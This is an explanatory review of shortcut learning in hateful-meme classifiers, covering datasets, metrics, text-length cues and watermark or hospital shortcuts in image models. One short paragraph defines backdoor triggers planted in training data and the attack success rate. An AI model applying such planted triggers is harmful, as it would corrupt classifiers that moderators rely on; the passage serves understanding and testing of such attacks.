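# Shortcut Learning in Meme Classifiers: Text Length, Surface Cues and Backdoor Triggers

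## What is a meme classifier meant to read, and what counts as a shortcut?

A meme classifier is a machine-learning model that assigns a label, such as hateful or harmless, to a picture with text on it. Such models are useful to social media companies, whose staff cannot inspect every post. Memes are hard to classify because the harm often comes from combining a picture and a sentence that are each innocent alone.

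Researchers train a classifier on memes that people have labelled. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until that output matches the labels. The model can use any property of the input to do this, such as a word, a face, the font or the length of the text. These properties are called features. The intended feature is the meme's harmful meaning, which the label should record. Shortcut learning occurs when the model relies on some other feature that correlates with the label in the training data but not elsewhere.

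### From picture to label

*The Hateful Memes Challenge* (Kiela, Firooz and colleagues, 2020) gives the example "love the way you smell today", which is an insult over a picture of a skunk but harmless over a picture of roses. The roses version can illustrate how a classifier processes a meme.

The classifier starts with pixels. Optical character recognition (OCR), software that finds letters in an image, returns the six words as a string. *Detecting Harmful Memes and Their Targets* (Pramanick, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2021) used Google's Vision service for this step, and *MemeLens* (Shahroor, Kmainasi and colleagues, 2026) used the free program EasyOCR. Errors at this step affect every later one. For example, if the software misses a line, the text encoder gets a shorter text than a human reader would.

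The text encoder splits the string into words or pieces of words and turns them into a list of numbers that represents the sentence. Kiela and colleagues used BERT, a language model pretrained on large amounts of text. An image encoder turns the picture into numbers too. For this, Kiela and colleagues tried ResNet-152, which computes features over the whole image, and Faster R-CNN, which computes them for regions that contain objects. The two kinds of input, or modalities, overlap because the words are still printed on the picture. To account for this, Sharma and Patil (2026), in *Small Cues, Big Consequences*, locate the printed text and drop the image patches it covers from one branch of their model.

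Fusion then combines picture and text. In late fusion, each modality has its own complete classifier, and the system averages the two scores. If the words of the rose meme score 0.2 for hatefulness and the picture 0.1, the meme scores 0.15. In early fusion, as in the model Visual BERT, words and image regions enter one network together, so the representation of each word can depend on the picture. An intermediate method joins the two lists of numbers end to end and trains a small network on the result. Kiela and colleagues call this middle fusion, but Aggarwal, Mehrabanian and colleagues (2024) call it late fusion in *Text or Image?*, so the terms need checking from paper to paper.

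Averaging separate scores for text and picture cannot classify some sets of memes correctly. Kiela and colleagues give a second mean meme, a tumbleweed with the words "look how many people love you". Suppose that swapping its text with the skunk meme's text produces two harmless memes. A late-fusion model adds a text score to a picture score and labels a meme mean if the sum exceeds a threshold. If the model labels both original memes correctly, their four scores add up to more than twice the threshold. The swapped memes contain the same four scores, which would have to add up to less than twice the threshold for both to be labelled harmless. The model therefore gets at least one of the four memes wrong. To get all four right, a model has to let the picture change how the words affect the result, which early fusion permits but does not guarantee.

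The last layer outputs a number between 0 and 1, and the system labels the meme hateful if the number exceeds a threshold, usually 0.5. Such pipelines remain in use. Sharma and Patil build theirs on CLIP, a pair of encoders trained to match pictures with captions, and *AHA-Memes* (2026), a benchmark of Arabic memes, includes separate text and image encoders among its baselines.

### Classification by prompt

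Vision-language models, which are language models that also accept pictures, do the same task by answering a question. The user supplies the meme with an instruction such as "Is this meme hateful? Answer yes or no." Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learn Before You Judge*, take the model's raw scores for the two answers and convert them into probabilities:

p(yes) = exp(z_yes) / (exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no))

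If the rose meme gets a raw score of 1 for "yes" and 3 for "no", the probability of "yes" is about 0.12, so the classifier labels it harmless.

A zero-shot prompt contains only the instruction. A few-shot prompt adds some solved examples, such as the three labelled memes in *Beyond Accuracy* (2026). A prompt's wording can affect results a good deal. In *From Native Memes to Global Moderation* (2026), the older model GPT-4o mini reached an F1 score (explained below) of 0.66 for Arabic with an English prompt but 0.32 with an Arabic one. Gemini 2.5 Flash stayed at about 0.76 with either.

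Developers can also fine-tune a vision-language model by continuing its training on labelled memes. Xu and colleagues did this with Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small open model. Its accuracy on the Hateful Memes dataset rose from 63.1% zero-shot to 72.2% after ordinary fine-tuning, and to 80.2% with their own three-stage method. During fine-tuning, a model can also learn a dataset's peculiarities. A zero-shot model has not been fine-tuned on the dataset, but it may have learned other shortcuts in earlier training.

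### Three datasets

Most research on memes draws on a few collections, and three recur. Kiela and colleagues at Facebook AI built Hateful Memes. Fersini, Gasparini and colleagues (2022) released MAMI (Multimedia Automatic Misogyny Identification) in *SemEval-2022 Task 5*. Pramanick and colleagues created HarMeme.

| | Hateful Memes | MAMI | HarMeme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 10,000 | 10,000 for training, 1,000 for testing | 3,544 |
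| Source | Memes from US social media groups, rebuilt with stock photographs | Twitter, Reddit and meme sites such as 9GAG and Imgur | Mainly Google Image Search, also Instagram; all on COVID-19 |
| Text | Recorded when annotators rebuilt the meme | Google OCR | Google OCR |
| Positive label | Hateful: attacks people on the basis of characteristics such as race, religion, sex or disability | Misogynous: an offensive, sexist or hateful scene that targets a woman or women | Harmful: could harm a person, an organisation, a community or society |
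| Share with that label | 37.6% overall, 50% of the test set | 50% | 35.2% |

The overall share for Hateful Memes comes from Aggarwal and colleagues. Their figure for HarMeme, 26.21%, does not match the dataset's own counts of 213 very harmful and 1,036 partially harmful memes.

Hateful Memes is the most artificial of the three. Its makers removed memes with slurs and replaced the original pictures with licensed ones of the same meaning. They also added benign confounders, which are harmless memes made by replacing only the picture or only the text of a hateful one. The original test set has 1,000 memes, but *Hateful Memes Challenge* (2021), a later paper with nearly the same title, also lists an "unseen" test set of 2,000 from the public competition. Scores on the two sets are not directly comparable. HarMeme's size also differs between papers because *MOMENTA* (Pramanick, Sharma and colleagues,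 2021) added memes on US politics.

The definitions also differ. A meme that ridicules a politician can count as harmful in HarMeme, but it is not hateful under Kiela and colleagues' definition unless it attacks a protected characteristic. People disagree about individual memes as well. Kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement, was about 0.68 for Hateful Memes, 0.70 for HarMeme and 0.58 for MAMI (which used a variant for more than two annotators). When a new group of trained annotators labelled the Hateful Memes test set, 84.7% of their answers matched the official label. The harm label therefore depends on the dataset's rules and is somewhat noisy.

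### How researchers score a classifier

Accuracy is the share of memes that a classifier labels correctly. It is misleading when the classes differ in size. On HarMeme's test set, for example, a classifier that labels every meme harmless has an accuracy of 64.76%.

Macro F1 corrects for this. For each class, precision is the share of memes given that label that deserve it, and recall is the share of memes deserving the label that get it. F1 combines the two:

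F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for each class, so a small class counts as much as a large one. A classifier that labels every meme harmless has a precision of 0.6476 and a recall of 1 on the harmless class, which gives an F1 of 0.786. It never identifies a harmful meme, so its F1 on the harmful class is 0. Its macro F1 is therefore 0.393, the figure Pramanick and colleagues report for this baseline.

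Accuracy and macro F1 can rank the same systems differently. Shahroor and colleagues compared models over 38 meme datasets, which cover humour and sentiment as well as harm. A text-only classifier had 65.0% accuracy and a macro F1 of 0.460. GPT-4.1, prompted zero-shot, had lower accuracy (61.2%) but a higher macro F1 (0.533).

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen hateful meme gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counted as half. Random scores give 0.5, often written as 50, and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC does not depend on a classification threshold, so it can differ sharply from accuracy. For example, a model that scores every harmless meme at 0.6 and every hateful one at 0.9 has a perfect AUROC, but with a threshold of 0.5 it labels everything hateful and gets 50% accuracy on a balanced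 test set. Kiela and colleagues recommend AUROC as the main measure for Hateful Memes, with accuracy alongside.

All three measures compare outputs with labels. None of them records which feature produced the output.

### Shortcuts

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more challenging conditions. They use two kinds of test to distinguish shortcuts from other rules. An i.i.d. ("independent and identically distributed") test uses new examples drawn in the same way as the training data, usually by splitting one collection at random. An o.o.d. ("out of distribution") test uses examples that differ systematically from the training data. An overfitted rule works on the training examples but fails the i.i.d. test. A shortcut passes the i.i.d. test but fails the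 o.o.d. test, and the intended rule passes both. "Shortcut" can also mean the feature such a rule relies on, which predicts the label in the training data but fails to when the data change.

They illustrate this with simple drawings rather than memes. A small neural network learned to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules could separate them: shape, location, or the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller). The network did very well on new images with the same layout, but when location no longer predicted the answer, its performance fell to random guessing. It had learned to use location, which fit the training images as well as shape did.

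The link between location and shape is a spurious correlation because it comes from how the researchers made the images and has nothing to do with what a star is. Meme datasets can contain spurious correlations too. HarMeme's makers gathered memes with a list of search phrases and then divided the collection into training and test sets, so any cue that the search brought in along with the harmful memes is likely to appear in both. We would therefore expect a high test score from a classifier that uses such a shortcut as well as from a good one.

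Testing for shortcuts on a second dataset changes more than the suspected cue. Geirhos and colleagues ask that an out-of-distribution test have a well-defined intended solution, but when a classifier trained on HarMeme is tested on Hateful Memes, the definition of the label changes along with the pictures. A classifier that had correctly learned to flag attacks on politicians would lose points on Hateful Memes without using any shortcut. A more precise test keeps the definition fixed and varies only the suspected cue.

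A backdoor trigger is a misleading feature planted deliberately. An attacker adds a mark to some training examples so that the trained model gives a chosen label whenever the mark appears. Like a shortcut, the trigger leads the model to tie a label to something other than the meme's meaning. Researchers measure how well a trigger works by the attack success rate, the share of marked test examples that receive the attacker's label.

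### A worked example: long texts and harmful meanings

Suppose someone collects 100 memes for training, and the harmful ones happen to be long rants while the harmless ones are brief, like the six words over the roses.

| | Harmful meaning | Harmless meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Long text | 50 memes, labelled harmful | none |
| Short text | none | 50 memes, labelled harmless |

The rules "harmful if the text is long" and "harmful if the meaning is harmful" both label all 100 memes correctly. Both also have perfect accuracy, macro F1 and AUROC on any test set where every harmful meme has long text and every harmless meme has short text. Collecting another million memes of these two kinds would not distinguish the rules.

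Two more rules fit equally well: "harmful if the text is long or the meaning is harmful", and "harmful only if both hold". The four rules differ only in what they predict for the empty cells. If we add long, harmless memes, such as the roses with a paragraph on pruning, the length rule and the "or" rule fail, but the meaning rule and the "both" rule still fit. Telling those two apart requires short, harmful memes, so a conclusive test needs examples in both empty cells.

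Real collections are rarely this lopsided, but a shortcut can still work well despite a few exceptions. If each empty cell held five memes, the length rule would get 100 of 110 memes right, an accuracy of 91%, but it would be wrong about all ten memes whose length and meaning point to different labels. On a test set with equal numbers in all four cells, its accuracy would be 50%, no better than chance.

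## Can the length of the text decide the label?

The example above paired long texts with harmful meanings by design. In real collections, harmful and harmless texts overlap in length, and the more they overlap, the less accurately a classifier can label them from length alone. Experiments on plain text show that neural networks rely almost completely on length when it separates the classes in the training data. Hardly anyone has measured whether meme classifiers do the same.

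### How length reaches a model

A meme classifier can recover a text's word count even though it does not receive the count as a separate input. The text encoder splits a longer text into more pieces, or tokens. A bag-of-words model, which counts how often each word in its vocabulary occurs, gets more non-zero counts from a long text than a short one. BERT and similar models also number the tokens' positions and put a marker at the end, so the marker's position shows the length.

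A model can also pick up text length through attention. In an attention layer, each token's new representation is a weighted average over all the tokens, with weights that add up to 1. If the weights are equal, the special token at the start of every text contributes a tenth of the average in a ten-token text and a fiftieth in a fifty-token text. Later layers can use that share as a measure of length.

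Software usually processes texts in batches of equal width, so it adds padding tokens to short texts and truncates long ones at a maximum length. Li (2025), in *Evaluating the Impact of Linguistic Features in Harmful Meme Detection*, set the maximum at 128 tokens for a BERT classifier. *TrollsWithOpinion* (2021), which introduced a dataset of troll memes, used a limit of 300 words because its longest meme had 306. Most models come with a mask that makes attention skip the padding, but the number of real tokens still varies with the length of the text and is therefore a length cue. Without the mask, the padding is one too. Differences in length beyond the maximum are lost, so a model with a limit of 256 tokens receives 256 whether the text has 300 or 3,000.

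OCR software also picks up words that are not part of the joke. *UPB at SemEval-2022 Task 5* (2022), which describes an entry in the MAMI competition, found dates, phone carriers, user names and website watermarks in the dataset's text. One such string, apparently from a phone screenshot, is ten words long. The median English meme caption in *From Perception to Punchline* (2025) is ten tokens long. Screenshot text can therefore double the length of a short meme's text without changing its message.

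Length is visible in the picture too, because printed words take up space. *DISARM* (2022), a model that identifies whom a harmful meme targets, uses an image encoder that divides a picture into 14 rows of 14 squares. A caption that fills two rows covers 28 of the 196 squares, and a paragraph that fills half the picture covers 98. To use this difference, the encoder has to distinguish lettering from background, but it does not have to read the words. The covered area is an imperfect measure of length, since people often shrink the font to fit a long text. Still, an experimenter who shortens only the OCR text leaves a length cue in the picture.

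### How much a length gap is worth

Suppose that half of the memes in a collection are harmful, and that word counts in both classes follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with the same standard deviation. Let d be the gap between the two means divided by that standard deviation. The best length rule puts its threshold halfway between the means, where the two curves cross. If harmful memes are the longer ones, the rule gets a harmful meme right unless its length is more than d/2 standard deviations below the harmful mean. The same holds in mirror image for harmless memes, so

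best length-only accuracy = Φ(d/2)

where Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below the point x standard deviations above its mean.

In an invented example, harmful memes average 18 words and harmless ones 12, with a standard deviation of 8. d is 6/8 = 0.75, the threshold is 15 words, and the accuracy is Φ(0.375), or about 65%. The AUROC is Φ(d/√2), about 0.70. To reach 90% accuracy, the means would have to be more than 20 words apart.

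Text-only classifiers often do no better than 65% accuracy on memes. The BERT classifier that Kiela and colleagues trained on the text of Hateful Memes had an accuracy of 62.8% and an AUROC of 0.69. A gap of six words, if the dataset had one, would be enough to produce a score of that size, although the score doesn't show that BERT used length.

Real word counts are skewed rather than normal, because they cannot fall below zero and a few memes are very long. *From Perception to Punchline* reports a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the length follows a bell curve, with a mean of 12.1 tokens and a median of 10. Those figures imply a standard deviation of about 8.2, close to the invented one. The formula still works if we calculate d from the logarithms. With means of 18 and 12 and that dataset's spread, the best accuracy from length alone is about 63%.

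Unequal class sizes affect the result more. On HarMeme's test set, labelling everything harmless gives an accuracy of about 65%. With the invented means and standard deviation, the best threshold would rise to about 22 words and the accuracy to 69%, only four points above that baseline. The text-only BERT classifier of Pramanick and colleagues scored 70.2% on HarMeme. Again, a modest length gap could account for most of the classifier's advantage over the baseline, but nobody has published the actual gap.

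### A fake-news classifier that called almost everything fake

In a text-only study, *When Benchmarks Mislead*, Haroon (2026) fine-tuned XLM-RoBERTa, a language model pretrained on 100 languages, to detect fake news in Urdu. The training collection, Ax-to-Grind, has 10,083 articles, about half of them fake. The fake articles average 117 words and the real ones 35. Haroon attributes this difference to how the dataset's makers gathered the articles, since genuine breaking news tends to be a brief agency dispatch, while fabricated stories tend to be longer opinion pieces.

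On held-out articles from Ax-to-Grind, the model had a macro F1 of 0.929. Haroon then tested it on Notri-Fact, a balanced collection of 13,388 articles in which both classes average 160 to 170 words. The model labelled 13,350 of them (99.7%) fake, and its accuracy was 50.1%. We would expect this from a model that treats long articles as fake, since almost every Notri-Fact article is long compared with those in Ax-to-Grind. A model trained on Notri-Fact, where length barely helps predict the label, did much better on Ax-to-Grind, with a macro F1 of 0.771.

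The paper reports a macro F1 of 0.005 for the failed test, which cannot be right. A model that labels every article in a balanced collection "fake" gets an F1 of about 0.67 on the fake class and 0 on the real class, so its macro F1 is about 0.33. The reported number appears to be the F1 of the real class alone. That F1 would be 0.005 if about 17 of the 38 articles the model labelled real were actually real, and this count also fits the accuracy of 50.1%.

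The error matters because Haroon concludes from the near-zero score that the model had learned a single rule unrelated to meaning, reasoning that an ordinary failure to generalise would give a score near 0.5. The corrected figure does not support this conclusion. Giving nearly every text the same label shows only that almost all the outputs fell on one side of the threshold, which a change of topic or style could also cause. For example, Notri-Fact has more cricket and film than Ax-to-Grind, and its texts join headline and body.

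To measure the effect of length, Haroon cut every Ax-to-Grind article to 50 words, then trained and tested a new model on the shortened texts. Macro F1 fell only from 0.929 to 0.922, so the first 50 words are enough to do well on Ax-to-Grind. The original model may still have used length, because a model with two good cues available may use either. The cut also doesn't remove the length cue. A real article of 35 words stays the same length while a long fake one is cut to 50, so a text of exactly 50 words is still more likely to be fake.

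Haroon tested the shortened-text model only on Ax-to-Grind. Testing it on Notri-Fact as well, with those articles also cut to 50 words, would have been more informative. If the model had begun to recognise real articles, length would be the likely cause of the original failure.

The typical gap is also smaller than the gap between the averages. Half of the Ax-to-Grind articles have 39 tokens or fewer and 90% have 193 or fewer, but the longest 5% have at least 545 and contain more than a quarter of all tokens.

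Haroon's other experiments make the length explanation less convincing. One model learned to detect irony from tweets, where ironic and other tweets both average about 14 words, so length could not have predicted the label. It also gave nearly every text the same label when tested on longer forum posts. The paper says that a technical error prevented this run from finishing, so the result is doubtful. A similar collapse happened between two collections of English news, whose articles averaged 1,127 and 558 tokens. The model read only the first 256 tokens of each article, so it could not detect much of the difference in length.

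### Planting a length cue

Baillargeon and Lamontagne (2023), in *Assessing the Impact of Sequence Length Learning on Classification Tasks*, avoided this ambiguity by creating the length cue themselves. They worked with text alone. They kept only negative Yelp reviews above 127 tokens and positive ones below that threshold, then fine-tuned RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, on them. They split the test reviews into a "Gap" set, which has the same pairing of length and label as the training data, and a "Reverse" set, which has short negative reviews and long positive ones.

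The model labelled every Gap review correctly and every Reverse review incorrectly. RoBERTa trained on unaltered reviews scored 98% and 97% on the same two sets, so the reversed reviews were not unusually hard. The model also scored 100% and 0% on Amazon reviews and on a task that asks whether a sentence answers a question. On a task with three labels, where guessing would get about 33%, it scored 100% and 13.3%.

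Baillargeon and Lamontagne then let the lengths of the two classes overlap to varying degrees. The accuracies for Yelp were:

| Overlap in the training data | Original test set | Gap | Reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88% (unaltered) | 98% | 98% | 97% |
| 80% | 94% | 99% | 89% |
| 50% | 75% | 99% | 43% |
| 25% | 64% | 100% | 19% |
| 0% | 56% | 100% | 0% |

Each row comes from a single training run, but the trend is steady, and Amazon reviews show the same one.

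The accuracies in the bottom row are close to the best a model could achieve using only length. If overlap means the area that the two length histograms share, that best accuracy is 1 minus half the overlap when the classes are equal in size. The unaltered Yelp reviews overlap by 88%, so length alone can classify at most 56% of them correctly. The model trained without any overlap also scored 56% on the original test set. For Amazon reviews, the calculation gives 54% and the model scored 53.4%.

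By the same measure, the invented memes with mean lengths of 18 and 12 words overlap by 71%, which would put them between the second and third rows. The table is not a reliable guide to accuracy on these memes, though, because Baillargeon and Lamontagne reduced the overlap with hard cut-offs. These create lengths at which only one class occurs, so length alone is enough to label those texts. Two overlapping bell curves never give such certainty, so a model would gain more from using the words as well.

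The researchers also trained parts of RoBERTa separately to find where it learns length. When they trained only the embedding layer, which holds the representations of tokens and positions, accuracy was about 55% on both the Gap and the Reverse set, so the model had not learned length. When they trained only the encoder layers, where attention operates, accuracy was 100% on the Gap set and 0% on the Reverse set. The encoder may still have used position information from pretraining.

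They then removed all training reviews outside the range of lengths that both classes share. For Yelp reviews with 25% overlap, this raised accuracy on the original test set from 64.5% to 97.5%, although it left far fewer reviews to train on. They also lengthened short reviews and shortened long ones with words supplied by a language model, which raised accuracy to 79.1% at 25% overlap but lowered it from 94.4% to 86.6% at 80% overlap. A small meme dataset has few examples to spare, but these results suggest that discarding some can be worthwhile if text lengths differ greatly between the classes.

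### Length in meme datasets

Text labeled harmful can differ considerably in length from text labeled harmless. In *SWSR* (2021), a dataset of 8,969 Chinese social media comments, sexist comments have on average 50% more characters than the others. For memes, the direct evidence is a few histograms and short descriptions of them. There appears to be no baseline that predicts a meme's harm label from text length alone, and no experiment that varies only the length and observes a meme classifier's output.

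Kiela and colleagues plot the token counts of hateful and harmless memes in Hateful Memes but give no averages. The benign confounders limit how well length can predict the label, since a hateful meme and the harmless version with a new picture have the same text and therefore the same length. Confounders with a new text may not impose the same limit, because the annotators' replacements could be systematically shorter or longer. In the published example, the replacement "skunks have a very particular smell" has six words, as does the original line.

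Pramanick and colleagues also plot text length for each harm class in HarMeme but give no figures. *DISARM* describes the lengths in a related dataset of memes about US politics. Most harmful memes there have texts of "length 16-18", while the harmless ones vary more. The paper does not give the unit, and its plots cover only the people and groups that the memes mention most often. For the Democratic Party, it puts most texts between 50 and 75, so the range of 16 to 18 cannot hold for all of these people and groups.

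If the description is broadly right, comparing average lengths would miss the cue. Suppose both classes have a mean of 17 words, but the standard deviation is 4 for harmful memes and 8 for harmless ones. Then d is 0, and no single threshold helps much. But the rule "harmful if the text has between 12 and 22 words" would be right about 66% of the time if the classes are the same size, slightly more often than the threshold of 15 words in the earlier example.

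*BanglaAbuseMeme* (2023), by contrast, reports that abusive and other memes in a Bengali dataset have similar distributions of word counts, with most texts containing 10 to 15 words. This is the clearest published statement about length and harm in memes. It suggests that length would be of little use to a classifier trained on that dataset, and it shows that harmful memes do not always differ from other memes in length.

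For MAMI, the closest evidence is indirect. Li trained classifiers on the text of each meme plus an automatic description of its picture, and deleted whole categories of words. One category was function words such as "the" and "you", which average about 11 per training example. Deleting a category had little effect on the decision between misogynous and harmless. Since losing 11 words shortens the text considerably, this is weak evidence against heavy reliance on length. But the deletions shorten the text in both classes, so a difference in length between them could remain.

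Length helps predict at least one other label. In *Dissecting the Meme Magic* (2021), which predicts whether a meme will go viral, 94.0% of viral memes have fewer than 15 words, and 31.9% of non-viral ones have more. With equal classes, a 15-word threshold would be about 63% accurate. Length may be a legitimate feature for that task, since short memes are quick to read and people may share them for that reason. A harm label is different because adding a harmless sentence to a meme should not make it hateful.

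A classifier that did learn length from Hateful Memes might also behave differently on memes from elsewhere, because the makers of that dataset rebuilt every meme in one format. *Memes in the Wild* (Kirk, Jun and colleagues, 2021) compared the dataset with 2,840 memes from Pinterest. An automatic classifier labelled 15.3% of the Pinterest memes as text without a picture, against 1.4% of Hateful Memes. The paper treats the 1.4% as errors, since Hateful Memes has only traditional memes. Screenshots made up 7.4% of the Pinterest memes and 3.0% of Hateful Memes. A common Pinterest format places the text outside the picture on a plain background, whereas Hateful Memes prints it in white across the picture. The number of words and the space they take up probably both differ between the two sets, but the paper did not compare text lengths, and the size of the differences is unknown.

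OCR errors complicate any such comparison. Kirk and colleagues found clusters of junk text in the Pinterest memes. When they replaced the clean text in Hateful Memes with OCR output for the same memes, the F1 score of a text-only BERT classifier trained on that dataset fell from 0.408 to 0.320, close to its 0.327 on the Pinterest memes. A drop between datasets can therefore come from changes in the extracted text rather than differences between the memes. Those changes affect both the wording and the length, and the experiment does not separate the two.

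### Tests for a length shortcut

The simplest test is a length-only baseline, a small classifier trained on word count. Its scores are reported next to those of the full model and the majority class. The classifier should be able to learn ranges as well as thresholds, in case the word counts of one class are less spread out. A second version can use the share of the picture that the words cover. If the baseline does no better than chance, length alone cannot explain a good test score. If it does well, the full model could be using length, but it could also have reached its score by reading the text.

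Truncation cuts all texts to the same maximum length, but the Urdu study shows that this proves little if the maximum is too high. To remove length differences completely, the cut has to be at or below the length of the shortest text, which would leave almost nothing of most memes. Even a cut at ten words can remove a punchline. A fall in accuracy may therefore come from lost meaning, and stable accuracy may mean that some of the length cue survived. If the classifier also sees the image, the cut words have to be removed from it too.

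Researchers can check whether a classifier relies on text length, without altering the memes, by building a length-matched test set. They sort the test memes into narrow bands by word count, such as 1 to 5 and 6 to 10 words, and draw equal numbers of harmful and harmless memes from each band. Length then predicts almost nothing about the label within a band. In the invented example, matching would leave about 710 memes from a balanced test set of 1,000. If a classifier does clearly worse on these than on 710 memes drawn at random from the full set, it probably relied on length or on something correlated with it, such as screenshots.

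A reversed test set is more sensitive because it makes the length rule fail on every meme. It would contain the harmful memes below 15 words and the harmless ones above, about 350 of the 1,000. With so few memes, an accuracy near 50% would have a margin of error of about five points either way. In *Truth over Tricks*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025) built reversed tests for misinformation in plain text, using sentiment, style, topic and the predictability of the wording as cues. On a dataset of rumours, reversing the link between sentiment and truth reduced one model's accuracy from 89.7% to 31.0%. They did not test length, but the same procedure would work for it.

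Adding neutral filler comes closest to changing length alone. For example, a researcher could add "this picture was taken in a garden on a Tuesday afternoon" to the meme of the roses and see whether its harmfulness score rises. The filler should not contain words already associated with a label in the training data, which rules out website watermarks. The researcher needs to test several fillers, because any one sentence may have its own effect. If the classifier also takes the image as input, the filler has to appear in the image too. Adding a blank box of the same size instead can show whether the score changes because part of the picture is covered.

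Li's thesis contains a useful control for text length. For each category of words, Li compared deleting the words with replacing each one with a placeholder. Both remove the same information, but only deletion shortens the text. If deletion changed a classifier's output and the placeholder did not, length would be a likely reason. But the placeholder is an unfamiliar token, so any difference would still need to be checked using ordinary filler words.

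## Which surface cues have image and image-text classifiers used?

Outside hate detection, researchers have found image classifiers relying on copyright tags, hospital equipment, watermarks and backgrounds instead of what they were meant to recognise. This evidence comes from photographs and X-rays, not memes. The cue closest to memes is text inside the image. Many image encoders learn to read such text by training on web captions, and it can outweigh what the image shows.

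### A copyright tag on horse pictures

PASCAL VOC 2007 is a collection of 9,963 photographs that researchers long used to compare image classifiers. Its makers gathered the pictures automatically from Flickr, where horse pictures often carried a copyright tag, according to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019). The organisers and participants of the PASCAL VOC competition did not notice the tags for years. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) found them on about a fifth of the horse pictures, at the bottom or bottom left.

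One study compared a Fisher vector classifier, an older kind of model that uses statistics of small image patches, with a neural network pretrained on ImageNet, a large photo collection. Their average precision for horses, which measures how well a model ranks horse pictures above the rest, was almost the same (80.5% and 81.6%). The researchers then divided each model's score among the pixels of the picture. The neural network's score came mostly from the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's came mostly from a corner containing a tag.

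Editing the pictures confirmed this. After the researchers erased the tag from a horse picture, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse. When they added the tag to a picture of a sports car, its answer changed from "car" to "horse". Erasing the tag made almost no difference to the neural network. These tests used individual pictures, so they do not show how much of the 80.5% depended on the tag. Since most horse pictures had no tag, the classifier must have used other cues too, and hurdles from riding competitions were one of them.

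The neural network used a different shortcut, the padding at the edges of photographs. The software had made photographs square by repeating the pixels at the border. For aeroplanes this usually produced strips of plain blue, which the network used as evidence of an aeroplane. *Explainable Deep One-Class Classification* (2020) reports that a later deep network also used the horse tag, bars and fences as cues.

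*Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) re-created the problem with horses and zebras, varying the share of training pictures with a watermark. At a share of 25%, the watermark already ranked near the top of 12 image segments by its contribution to the output, but it changed test accuracy by only 3.6 percentage points, so a small change in accuracy can hide considerable reliance on a cue. At the largest share, the difference was 50 points, because the network classified every picture with a watermark as a zebra and every other picture as a horse.

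### Hospital differences in chest X-rays

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a neural network on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The label was "pneumonia" for 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays but only 1.2% of the NIH ones. The network's AUROC was 0.931 on new X-rays from both places together, 0.805 on Mount Sinai's alone and 0.733 on the NIH's alone.

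The combined score is higher because the hospital helps predict the label. Mount Sinai supplied 91% of the pneumonia cases but only 20% of the other X-rays. Ranking every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one gives an AUROC of 0.861 without using any information about the lungs.

The network could easily have learned to do this. The researchers trained a second network to recognise the hospital, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the X-rays from these two sources. One visible cue was a metal token that technicians place in a corner of the image to mark the patient's left or right side. But when the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 were each enough to identify the source with at least 95% certainty, so cropping out the token would not have hidden the source.

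Zech and colleagues instead removed the link between hospital and label. They drew new sets of 20,000 patients, half from each source, and kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5%. When both sources had a rate of 5%, the network's AUROC was 0.739 on new X-rays from the same sources and 0.732 on X-rays from a third hospital system, in Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the AUROC rose to 0.899 on the same sources but was only 0.641 in Indiana. That gap is much too large to be chance, but Indiana had just 39 pneumonia cases, so its two scores are too uncertain to show that the unbalanced training made the network worse there.

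*Machine learning applied on chest x-ray can aid in the diagnosis* (2021) points out that most published COVID-19 classifiers used X-rays from a database of children aged one to five as their examples without the disease. If the COVID-19 patients were adults, a model could score well by recognising children.

### A watermark for cartons

In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022) noticed that many training pictures for "carton", one of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet's standard benchmark, have a Chinese watermark across the middle naming a carton factory or a contact person. None of the carton pictures in the validation set, which researchers use for testing, has one. The network ResNet-50 recognised 48% of the validation cartons, compared with 76% of validation pictures overall.

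The researchers then added a transparent Chinese watermark to every validation image. ResNet-50's accuracy on cartons rose by 40 points, while its overall accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%. The new watermark repeated the Chinese word for "shortcut" instead of naming a factory, so the network seems to have reacted to the presence of the characters rather than their meaning.

However, the fall of 26.7 points overstates the carton shortcut, because the average probability that ResNet-50 gave to "carton" rose by only 7.6 points. The network probably mistook many of the pictures for something else. The watermark may have obscured the objects, or it may also raise the scores of other classes. Bykov, Müller and Höhne (2023), in *Mark My Words*, found evidence for the second explanation. They added seven random characters to each of 998 photographs and recorded the outputs of 20 networks. Chinese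 characters raised the scores for "monitor", "broom", "apron" and "safe" as well as "carton". In one network, GoogLeNet, up to 285 of the 1,000 classes were sensitive to them. Latin letters mostly raised the scores of classes for which writing is a reasonable cue, such as "web site" and "book jacket".

Newer and larger models rely on the watermark less, but it still affects them. Li and colleagues tested CLIP without training it on ImageNet, and it lost 4.4 points overall but gained 12 on cartons. ImageNet has only 50 validation pictures per class, so the 12-point gain amounts to six pictures. A much larger network trained only on ImageNet lost 3.5 points overall but gained 30 on cartons. Li and colleagues also found watermarked cartons in LAION, a collection of web pictures and captions, which may explain why models trained on web data use the cue.

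Discarding the features that respond most to Chinese characters partly remedies this shortcut. Bykov and colleagues did this with a pretrained network before training a new final layer on another photo collection. Dropping the most sensitive 0.5% of features greatly reduced the new classifier's response to the characters, and dropping up to 10% had no significant effect on its accuracy.

### Backgrounds in place of objects

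Backgrounds differ from tags and watermarks because their link with the label often exists outside the dataset too. Fish tend to be in water, for example, but a classifier that relies on the water can fail on a fish at a market.

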